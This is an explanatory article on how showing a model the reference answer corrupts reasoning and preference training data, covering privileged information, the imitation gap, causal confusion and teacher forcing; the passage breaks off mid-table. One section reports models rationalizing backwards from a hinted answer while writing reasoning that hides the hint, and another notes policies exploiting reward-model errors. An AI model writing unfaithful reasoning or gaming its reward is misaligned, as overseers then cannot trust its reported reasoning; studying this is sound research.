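# How showing models the reference answer can corrupt preference and reasoning data

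## Where reference answers enter a training pipeline

Developers train many language models on text that other models wrote, such as solutions to mathematics problems, programs, critiques, and verdicts on which of two responses is better. For a large share of these tasks, the developer already has a reference answer, also called a gold answer, and can put it in the prompt of the model that writes the text. This is an easy way to fill gaps in a dataset, but the model writing the text then has an answer that the model trained on it won't have once deployed.

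A word problem about spoons, printed in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026), shows the mechanics. Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, and her husband gives her another package of five. She uses three to sample her stew and has twelve when she sets the table. How many spoons were in the package she bought? If the number is x, then x + 5 − 3 = 12, so x = 10. The paper also gives a wrong student answer, 4, which results from subtracting the three used spoons instead of adding them back.

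Suppose a model makes that mistake on every attempt. A correctness filter, which keeps a solution only if its final answer matches the gold answer, discards all the attempts, and the problem drops out of the training set. To get a solution it can keep, the pipeline prompts the model again with the problem, the answer 10, and a request for reasoning that leads to it. The model might now write that Julia's package held 10 spoons, that her husband's 5 bring the total to 15, and that using 3 leaves 12, as the problem requires. Every statement is true, and the filter keeps the solution because its final answer matches. The pipeline then pairs the solution with the original prompt, which doesn't include the answer, and trains a student model on the pair.

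The stored example doesn't show where the 10 came from, because the writer copied it from the reference answer and then checked it. Checking a candidate answer is good practice, but a student that learns to open solutions this way has no answer to copy. It has to guess one, which may work on easy problems but is less likely to work on hard ones.

In this story, only the wording of the solution is invented. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, describe the same steps as a common recipe and find that it can make the student markedly worse. Retrying failed problems with the answer as a hint, then leaving the hint out of the training prompt, goes back to Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*.

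### How text becomes a training signal

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with responses, making each token of the response (a word or part of a word) more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the response contains a trace, the written reasoning that precedes the final answer, most of the tokens the model learns to predict belong to the trace and only the last few to the answer.

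Many qualities of a response have no single correct answer to imitate, and for these developers collect comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual sequence. A fine-tuned model produces two responses to one prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, which makes a preference pair. A reward model then learns to give each response a score such that the scores predict the marks. The link between scores and marks is the Bradley-Terry model:

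$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ when both answer the same prompt $x$. The rewards of the two responses are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The result depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each response an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance.

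In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own responses, and training makes the tokens of high-reward responses more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. For mathematics and code, a program can supply the reward instead, by comparing the final answer with the gold answer or running the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this wherever a task allows it, because a policy can find and exploit the errors of a learned reward model. A program like this usually checks little beyond the answer or the tests. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that the rules used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rewarded a matching final answer and a correct format, but did not evaluate the trace.

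Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above, reward minus a penalty for drift, and worked out which policy maximizes it. That policy is the starting model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. One can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

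$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of preference pairs, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from that reference. $g$ therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training started. Lowering the loss raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the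 model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO can both train on finished text from any source. Their losses do not account for whether the writer's prompt contained more than $x$. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, however, the policy writes from the same prompt it will receive when deployed. Such text is on-policy, while text from another model, or from the same model under a different prompt, is off-policy.

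### Five places for the answer

Privileged information is information available during training but not when the model is used. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gives hints, verified answers and reference rationales as examples for language models. A reference answer can enter a training pipeline at five points.

| Use of the gold answer | What has access to it | Must the trained model later do without it? |
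|---|---|---|
| Filtering finished traces | The filter | Yes, but it learns from traces written without it |
| Grading responses | The checker or grader | Yes, but it wrote its own attempts without it |
| In the generator's prompt | The writer of the trace | Yes, after learning from traces written with it |
| In a critic's or judge's prompt | The writer of the feedback or verdict | Yes, if the critic or judge will face cases with no gold answer |
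| In a value function | The value function only | The policy must, and never had it; the value function need not |

Filtering and grading both compare an answer with a reference, but they give the student different things to learn from. *VeriEvol* (2026), a pipeline for mathematics problems with images, stores its verified examples in two forms. The version for supervised fine-tuning keeps the trace for the student to imitate. The version for reinforcement learning deletes the trace and keeps the answer with instructions for checking it, so the policy has to produce its own reasoning. When no exact check exists, a judge can grade against a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, instead of a gold answer.

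Putting the answer in the generator's prompt is tempting because verified question-answer pairs are plentiful and written derivations are scarce. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this practice in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. In their experiments, the answer is often a complete response to an open-ended request, and the model has to supply thinking that might have led to it, so the practice is not limited to problems with numerical answers.

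For a judge, a model that scores responses or picks the better one, the gold answer may be a preference label. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a variant in which a model receives the correct verdict on a pair of responses and writes a justification for it. A judge then trains on the justification and the verdict, with only the prompt and the two responses as input. After training, this judge has to compare unlabelled responses without being given the correct verdict. A judge used only to grade training responses against a reference can always keep the reference in its prompt. Critics, the models that write feedback on a response, also divide into those that will have a reference when they are used and those that won't.

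The value function is the one learned component that can be given the reference answer for as long as it is in use. This network, often called a critic, estimates partway through a response what reward the finished response will earn, so that the training procedure can credit tokens for doing better than expected. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) gave this network the reference answer, while the policy received only the problem and its own text so far, and they discarded the network after training. They point out that the problem already determines its answer, so showing the answer leaves the ideal estimate unchanged and only makes it easier for a finite network to approximate.

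The researchers still saw a risk of overfitting with this arrangement. In their small test, with 1,460 problems, the policy's training reward rose faster, but its accuracy on a held-out mathematics competition peaked earlier and then declined. The design predates language-model training. *Le Critique* (2026) traces it to robotics work from 2017 in which the value function received the full state of a simulator and the policy did not.

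### A correct response with a misleading origin

For the generator and the judge, the distinction that matters is whether the writer of a trace saw the gold answer. Let $q$ be a problem, $a$ its gold answer and $c$ a trace. An answer-blind writer sees only the problem and samples from $P(c \mid q)$, while an answer-conditioned writer samples from $P(c \mid q, a)$. The student will have only $q$. If $c$ is correct, ends in $a$ and carries the right label, does it still matter to the student which distribution $c$ came from?

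Lee and colleagues observe that pipelines that rely on a correctness filter assume that showing a model the reference answer does not corrupt the data. The assumption has some merit. Textbook authors know a theorem before they write its proof, and readers still learn from the proof. Showing the answer can also keep hard problems in the training set that would otherwise be lost. If a writer would have reached the answer in much the same way unaided, solutions written with and without it have nearly the same distribution, and there is little to worry about.

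By contrast, Peng and colleagues argue that a writer that already knows the answer produces confident, linear text with little exploration, and that a student that imitates this style has no method for solving problems whose answer is unknown. They add that writing toward a known answer, which the literature calls rationalization, need not lower a response's surface quality or final accuracy. Their argument establishes only that checking answers for correctness is the wrong way to detect the effect. Experiments are needed to determine how large it is and on which tasks.

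Reading a model's written reasoning may not do much to reveal whether it rationalized a supplied answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a case in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hard mathematics problem and an incorrect hint. The model worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it, and the researchers needed to examine its internal computations to discover this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) describe the same behaviour on multiple-choice questions, where models shift toward a hinted option and write reasoning that never mentions the hint. Both observations concern models answering questions, not student models trained on their output, so they leave open how much harm the rationalization does.

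Wrong labels are a separate problem from reasoning written to reach a preset answer. Ikram and colleagues wanted realistic student errors for testing tutoring systems, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a word problem about a package of spoons and asked for reasoning that ends in the wrong answer, 4. The model set up the equation correctly and reached the right answer, 10, but then added that since Julia had used 3 of her original spoons, the package size was 10 − 6 = 4. The final answer is false, which any comparison with the true answer would reveal. It was also fixed before the reasoning began, which shows here only because the last step is absurd. If the target had been 10, the final answer would have been correct, and no absurd step would have shown that it was fixed in advance.

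Research on faulty labels addresses the first fault. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), for instance, compares a training judge's verdicts with those of a more trusted judge on the same responses, and examines whether their agreement predicts how good the resulting policy will be. This method can find mistaken verdicts, but it can't detect a problem caused by what the writer knew when every label is right.

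Models that haven't seen the reference answer also write bad derivations of correct answers. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such solutions into six kinds. They illustrate one kind by cancelling the sixes in 16/64, which happens to give 1/4. A careful reader can find the line where that goes wrong, whereas the solution that opens with Julia's 10 spoons contains no false line.

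Test-set contamination, finally, has the opposite effect on scores. When test questions leak into the training data, the model can recall their answers during the test, and its score overstates its ability. A student trained on answer-conditioned traces does not have the answer at test time, and Lee and colleagues observed performance losses on problems held out of the training set. Removing every test question from a dataset would therefore not change how the remaining traces were written.

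A model writing solutions may already have the answer even when its prompt contains only the problem. Mang and colleagues made a model answer competition problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of the problems where the model's written solutions had jumped to the right result without justification, compared with 63% of the problems where its solutions were flawed in other ways. They think memorization from earlier training is a likely contributor, though other causes are possible.

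## What a student can learn from a teacher that has extra information

Before putting the gold answer in a model's prompt, a developer should ask whether the student could ever act on what the teacher saw. Researchers studied versions of this question long before language models wrote training data. In classification, they found that a teacher's extra information sometimes helps the student and usually does little harm when it doesn't. In navigation and control, however, a student that copies a better-informed teacher can perform worse than a student that had no teacher.

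### Extra information as a measure of difficulty

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced learning using privileged information in 2009. In their framework, each training example has an input $x$, a label $y$ and some extra ("privileged") information $z$. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a biopsy, where the input is an image of the tissue, the extra information is an oncologist's report on the image, and the label records whether the tissue is cancerous. The trained classifier has to work from the image alone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) traces the teachers that see the answer, now common in language-model training, back to this framework.

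Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, extends the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Real classes usually overlap, so the ordinary method gives every training example a slack, which is the amount by which that example may fall short of the margin. An example on the wrong side of the boundary needs a large slack. The slacks are unknowns, one per example, and the method must estimate them from the same data as the boundary itself. SVM+ computes them from the extra information instead:

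$$\min_{w,b,u,d}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert u\rVert^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i=\langle u,z_i\rangle+d$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1, and $w$ and $b$ define the boundary. The vector $u$ and the number $d$ turn the extra information $z_i$ into the slack $\xi_i$. The constant $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalized, and $\gamma$ keeps the slack function simple. At test time, the classifier uses only $w$ and $b$.

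In this method, the extra information $z$ determines how much error training tolerates on each example (its slack), not what the classifier should output. A report that describes an image as ambiguous can therefore stop that image from distorting the classifier's boundary. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) explains that examples with similar extra information also receive related slacks, whereas the ordinary method treats every slack as independent.

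Extra information may help the student learn faster. The ordinary method approaches the best available boundary at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the number of examples $n$. If an oracle supplied the true slacks, the rate would be $1/n$. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) illustrates the difference as needing 100 examples instead of 10,000. SVM+ uses $z$ in place of the oracle, which works only if difficulty is a simple function of $z$. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), Vapnik and Vashist derived their faster rate for the case where the class of functions on the extra information is low-dimensional.

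Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013) later proved in *Learning Using Privileged Information* that an ordinary support vector machine with a suitable weight on each training example can reproduce any SVM+ solution, but that SVM+ cannot reproduce every weighted solution. The effect of the oncologist's reports on SVM+ is therefore equivalent to counting some images more heavily than others. A gold answer in a generator's prompt influences the student much more directly, because it changes the text that the student learns to write.

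### Distilling a teacher that has the extra information

Generalized distillation, the method of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, is closer to current practice. Training first produces a teacher that predicts the label from $z$. The teacher then assigns each example a soft label, a probability for every class. Finally, the student, which receives only $x$, trains on a mixture of the true labels and the soft ones:

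$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\,p_s(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\,p_s(x_i)\big)\Big],\qquad s_i=\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_t(z_i)/T\big)$$

Here $p_s(x_i)$ is the student's vector of class probabilities, $f_t$ is the teacher's raw output, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which penalizes the student for assigning low probability to the target. Raising the temperature $T$ makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme. The imitation parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the student learns from the teacher instead of the true labels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely).

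Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that soft labels carry more information per example than hard ones, so a student should learn faster from them, especially when data are scarce. They tested this on simulated problems with 50 input features and 200 training examples, setting $\lambda$ to 1 so that the student was trained only to imitate the teacher.

| Extra information | Accuracy with $z$ at test time | Student trained without a teacher | Student trained by distillation |
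|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance to the true boundary, when the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| A noise-free copy of the input | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three relevant features, the same three for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three relevant features, a different three for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

Distances to the boundary helped because they showed which labels noise had flipped. But a more accurate teacher does not guarantee a more accurate student. The noise-free copy of the input made the teacher much more accurate but produced no significant gain for the student. The noise in the student's input was independent of everything the teacher had, so the soft labels could not help the student remove it.

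### Does the extra information cause the gains?

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, reran several of the experiments behind these methods and were left sceptical. In the noisy-label simulation, they found the same large gain with 200 examples. But the student without a teacher improved from 87% to 92% with 500 examples and to 95% with 2,000, where it matched the distilled student. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher saw full images and the student saw shrunken ones. The original study had stopped training after 50 passes through the data, and the advantage of the student with a teacher disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer.

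They also examined TRAM, a method in which two output heads share the lower layers of a network and only one head receives $z$. TRAM performed just as well when they replaced $z$ with a vector of zeros, which suggests that its gains came from the architecture. An earlier test of SVM+ gave a similar result with random numbers as the extra information.

Neither generalized distillation nor TRAM beat an ordinary network on any of four real datasets, which covered shopping, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. The extra information was useful in all four. On the shopping data, a model that could use customers' clicks to predict purchases scored 73.2 on a scale where chance is 0, while the ordinary network scored 63.1 and the distilled student scored 62.9.

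Theory gives some reason to doubt that a student benefits from a teacher's extra information. Provodin and colleagues found that, in a linear model whose extra features are independent of the ordinary ones, distillation slightly increases the student's estimation error. The teacher has more coefficients to estimate from the same data, and the student inherits the added noise. They claim only that nobody had convincingly demonstrated transfer in realistic settings, not that it is impossible. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) later reported a similar result for language models in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* Much of one small model's improvement under a teacher that saw the reference answer also occurred when the teacher did not see it.

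A pipeline should include a control in which the teacher gets no gold answer, or a meaningless one. Without this control, a developer can easily credit the gold answer with gains that came from longer training or from distillation in general.

### The imitation gap

In most of these classification experiments, the student at worst failed to improve. A short derivation shows why copying is more dangerous when the student must choose actions.

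Let $\pi_T(a \mid x,z)$ be the probability that the teacher takes action $a$ when it has both the input and the extra information, and let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the student's probability when it has only the input. Imitation training minimizes the cross-entropy between them:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid x,z)\,\log\pi(a\mid x)$$

Now fix one input $x$. The student's term doesn't depend on $z$, so the average over $z$ applies only to the teacher:

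$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid x)\,\log\pi(a\mid x),\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_T(a\mid x,z)\,\big|\,x\big]$$

The cross-entropy between two distributions is smallest when they are equal, so the best possible imitator is $\pi=\bar\pi$, the average of the teacher's behaviour over everything $z$ might have been. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* for any student flexible enough to represent the average. They call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. The term also refers to the reward the student loses.

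A classifier should predict this average. If 30% of the images that look a certain way show cancer, averaging the teacher's confident verdicts on them gives the correct forecast, 30%. But the average can be a very bad policy for an agent that has to act.

Suppose an agent faces two identical doors. The right one pays +1 and the wrong one costs 10. The agent can also check first and then open the right door, which pays 0.8 after the cost of checking. A teacher that already has the location of the prize opens the right door immediately and earns 1 every time. It never checks, because checking would waste 0.2. The prize is behind each door half the time, so the student learns to open each door with probability one half, and its expected reward is

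$$\tfrac12(+1)+\tfrac12(-10)=-4.5$$

The student would have earned 0.8 by checking the location. Its reward is 5.5 points below the teacher's, but only 0.2 of that gap unavoidably results from not being given the location. The other 5.3 points are lost because the student copies a teacher that never needed to check.

More demonstrations wouldn't help, since the loss is already at its minimum. Filtering for correctness wouldn't help either, because every demonstration ends at the right door. In a written solution, the closest counterpart is deriving the answer, which the solution that opened with Julia's 10 spoons left out.

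Because mistakes are penalized so heavily, partial clues are enough only if the student can infer the hidden fact from them almost perfectly. If the input points to the right door with probability $p$, a student that imitates the teacher opens the likelier door with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, so it earns $1-22p(1-p)$ on average. This exceeds 0.8 only when $p$ is above about 99.1%.

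Weihs and colleagues tested a harsher version, Poisoned Doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the student must find by trial and error. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the teacher is told which one gives 2. Imitation alone ended with an average reward of −0.59, worse than the 0 from reinforcement learning without a teacher. Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because the student first has to unlearn guessing among the other doors and then find the code by chance.

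Another test, set on a grid, varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did nearly as well as possible when their teacher's view matched their own, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second copy of the student by imitation alone and measures how closely that copy can reproduce the teacher in each situation. The main student imitates the teacher where the copy can do so closely, and learns mostly from reward elsewhere. ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 on Poisoned Doors. In simulated homes, it reached a given point in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. Plain reinforcement learning was slightly better at finding a named object, succeeding in 31.6% of episodes compared with ADVISOR's 29.9%. ADVISOR also needs a reward and an environment to explore,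 which a file of finished solutions doesn't provide.

### Finding out along the way

A student that starts without the hidden fact may still work it out from what happens next, depending on how it treats its own earlier actions.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the correct box, so in recordings of this expert the opened box always contains the prize. When a model trained on these recordings acts by itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, but the expert's choice was evidence only because the expert had inside information. The paper calls this error self-delusion.

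They also simulated choosing among five slot machines, using a model of an expert who favours the best machine. In one run, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. When the calculation instead treated the imitator's past actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about their hidden causes, the imitator tried several machines and tended to settle on the best one.

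Ortega and colleagues propose training such behaviour through counterfactual teaching. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the loss applies to the model's prediction of the expert's choice. This requires an expert who can respond to the model's attempts. They show that recorded demonstrations are generally not enough without assumptions about what was hidden, even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events.

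The spoon solution may be a similar case. A student trained on many solutions that begin with a correct, copied number might learn to rely just as much on any number it has just written. Ortega and colleagues didn't test this, and they expect self-delusion to matter little when the observations already reveal most of the hidden information.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, work out when a student can catch up with a teacher that sees a fact hidden from the student. On-policy imitation can match the teacher's average reward over a long enough episode if the history of the episode eventually reveals that fact, the student can recover from its early mistakes, and the student's class of policies is rich enough. In DAgger, a standard on-policy method, the student acts and the teacher labels the situations that the student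 gets into.

Off-policy copying has no such guarantee. Its bound sums the errors from every step, so early mistakes can count for the whole episode. Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight for some problems. In their five-armed version of the slot-machine problem, the off-policy student sometimes repeated its first choice indefinitely and still succeeded at the chance rate of one in five after 2,000 steps of feedback. The on-policy student matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) generalizes the theory to hidden information that changes during an episode.

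Neither condition holds at the two doors. A wrong choice carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, so the student can't recover. On-policy labels wouldn't help either, because in front of the closed doors the informed teacher's label is still to open one of them. On-policy training changes which situations the student learns from, but the student still learns the average of the teacher's choices in each one.

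### More input can make a student worse

Giving the student more information to make up for what only the teacher sees can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model whose camera view includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking. A model with the dashboard masked has to attend to pedestrians instead, and drives well.

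This fault differs from the imitation gap because the extra information is in the student's own input. It matters to anyone building a pipeline because prediction accuracy, the usual measure of training success, can improve while performance gets worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in the video game Pong, the model predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also cite another group's driving results, in which a model given the car's past positions had lower prediction error but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for a model without them.

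One remedy is to train a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset the expert relied on by querying the expert or trying the candidate policies in the environment. Under mild assumptions, a policy provably needs the correct causes to keep working when it moves from recorded situations to those its own actions create. Researchers still disagree about whether to call the problem causal confusion or attribute it to that shift alone. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats it as unsolved under either name, because each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert queries during training.

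### A student that could see what its teacher saw

Privileged teachers have also had clear successes. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trained a driving agent in two stages. The teacher received an exact overhead map of the simulated world, with lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student received the image from one forward-facing camera, its own speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The student was trained to copy the teacher, and it completed every route of a standard benchmark in a town it had never driven in.

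The map and the image show the same scene. Lane markings appear in both, and a red light on the map is usually visible in the image. The student could therefore recover most of the hidden state from its own observations, and the average of the teacher's choices over $z$ given $x$ was close to the teacher's actual choice. The student didn't need to reconstruct the map to benefit. A system that Chen and colleagues built to predict the map from the image and then drive by that prediction completed at most 65% of the routes in the new town.

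Later results in the same paper suggest that the student does worse when the image is harder to interpret. On a newer version of the simulator, with no other traffic, both teacher and student completed all the routes in weather the student had trained in. In weather new to the student, the teacher, whose map looks the same in any weather, still completed all the routes, while the student completed 70%.

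Access to the map wasn't enough by itself, however. Chen and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the method on the benchmark's navigation routes:

| Training method | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Student copies the original expert directly | 20% |
| Student copies the privileged teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| The same, with the teacher also labelling the student's own drives | 64% |
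| Recorded drives, with the teacher's choice for every possible command | 96% |
| Both additions together | 100% |

The plain two-stage version did no better than direct copying. The privileged teacher helped because it could respond in any situation and to any command, even a sudden instruction to turn right in the middle of a left turn. A fixed set of answer-conditioned solutions resembles the setup in the 16% row because it contains one response per problem and none to the student's own attempts.

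### Testing whether to share the answer

The derivation of the imitation gap suggests that extra information $z$ is safer in two cases, because averaging over it loses nothing. The first is when the student's input determines $z$, so there is only one value to average over. The second is when $z$ is the same for every problem, such as a rule about how to format answers or round decimals, because the student can absorb the rule into its parameters over many examples. Extra information is riskier when it is a separate fact for each problem that the student can't infer, and riskier still when a wrong guess has serious consequences or the teacher skips the steps that would have uncovered the fact.

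Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran simulations that roughly make this comparison. When the teacher had the three relevant features and they were the same for every example, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 89% to 97%. When the relevant features differed from example to example, the student stayed near chance. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the student was a linear model and couldn't have represented the correct rule however it was taught.

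A mathematics problem determines its answer, but a student can infer only the answers it is able to work out. A reference answer may therefore be nearly harmless on easy problems and a hidden fact on hard ones, and it may stop being hidden as the student improves. Developers can estimate how hard a problem is for the student by sampling it several times without the answer and counting how often it succeeds. They are most tempted to supply the answer when the student fails every attempt, which is also when the student is least able to infer it.

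## How training on correct prefixes can hide a missing skill

Even when the writer of a solution never saw the gold answer, the student gets help in training that it will not have later. When it learns to predict the twentieth word of the solution, it is given the correct first nineteen, but once deployed, it has to continue from whatever nineteen words it wrote itself.

Researchers call this way of training teacher forcing, and all supervised fine-tuning uses it. For a prompt $x$ and a reference response with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, training maximizes

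$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

In use, the model's own output takes the place of $t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}$. DPO computes the probability of a finished response with the same sum.

Training on correct prefixes is harmless in principle because, by the chain rule of probability, a model that predicted every next token with the right probability would also write whole responses with the right probability. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) distinguish two ways this can fail in practice. A good predictor can make small errors that accumulate as it writes, or training can fail to produce a good predictor at all.

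### Errors that accumulate in use

Suppose a model gets 1% of tokens wrong even after a correct prefix, and a single error ruins the response. If the errors are independent, a 200-token response has no errors with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so about 87% of responses fail. Real models can sometimes correct a mistake. But a mistake also leaves the model continuing from text unlike what it trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. This mismatch between the prefixes a model sees in training and in use is called exposure bias.

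*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed training a model partly on its own output. Before each prediction, the method randomly chooses whether the previous token is the true one or one the model generated, and it chooses generated tokens more often as training goes on. On image captioning, scheduled sampling raised a score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only generated tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. The method contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition.

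*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) argues that scheduled sampling trains models on the wrong objective. Suppose the training data contain "New York" and "Los Angeles" in equal numbers. The recorded phrase is "Los Angeles", but the coin flip selects the model's own first word, which is "New". The target for the second word is still "Angeles", so the model learns to write "New Angeles". If half of the first words come from the model, the best prediction after "New" gives "York" a probability of only 75%. If all of them do, the probability falls to 50%, and the first word no longer affects the prediction of the second.

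Huszár shows that this holds in general for two-symbol sequences: the optimum moves towards predicting each symbol from its position and ignoring the prefix, and more data doesn't help. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts this inconsistency in scheduled sampling but notes that the method improves results on some tasks. Huszár guessed that stopping the training early partly explained the competition result. He thought the original problem arose instead because standard training penalizes a model heavily for missing anything in the data and only lightly for writing things that never occur there.

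DAgger escapes the objection because its teacher labels the student's own attempts: a teacher shown "New" would supply "York".

### A decision that training never teaches

The second failure occurs during training, and Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small task to isolate it. The task uses path-star graphs, in which several unbranched chains of nodes, called arms, lead out from a start node. The prompt lists every edge in shuffled order, then gives the start and a goal, which is the last node of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the start to the goal. The nodes are numbered randomly for each graph.

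Suppose a graph has two arms from the start node 3, 3→9→1→6 and 3→4→8→2, and the goal is 6. Going forwards, the model must choose between 9 and 4, and neither edge out of node 3 shows which is right. Going backwards, it has no choices to make, because the only edge into 6 comes from 1, the only edge into 1 comes from 9, and the only edge into 9 comes from 3.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model doesn't need to work backwards for most of the path. To predict the node after 9, it can look up the edge that begins with 9, because the correct prefix already contains the 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup is easy to learn and works for every node except the first one after the start. Once the model has learned it, the nodes it works for no longer contribute to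 learning. The only remaining signal comes from the first step, which the model can get right reliably only if the entire backward search is right, so getting part of the search right doesn't improve its prediction.

Consider a graph with five arms and a model that must write five nodes. It copies the start from the prompt, guesses the next node, and looks up the other three:

$$\text{tokens correct}=\frac{4+\tfrac15}{5}=84\%,\qquad \text{paths correct}=\tfrac15=20\%$$

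With two arms and 20 nodes, the same behaviour gets 97.5% of tokens and half the paths right. A developer who monitored only token accuracy on held-out data would think the model was nearly perfect, even though it had learned nothing about finding a path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found almost exactly these path accuracies. They trained a small transformer from scratch, GPT-2 Large from its pretrained weights, and a model with the recurrent Mamba architecture, each on 200,000 graphs. They also tried writing the training paths backwards, from goal to start, and "teacherless" training, which replaced the correct prefix with copies of a dummy token so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The table shows how often each model found the complete path on new graphs with five arms and five-node paths.

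| Training | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher forcing | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Path written backwards | 100% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| No correct prefix | 0% | 99.0% | 0% |

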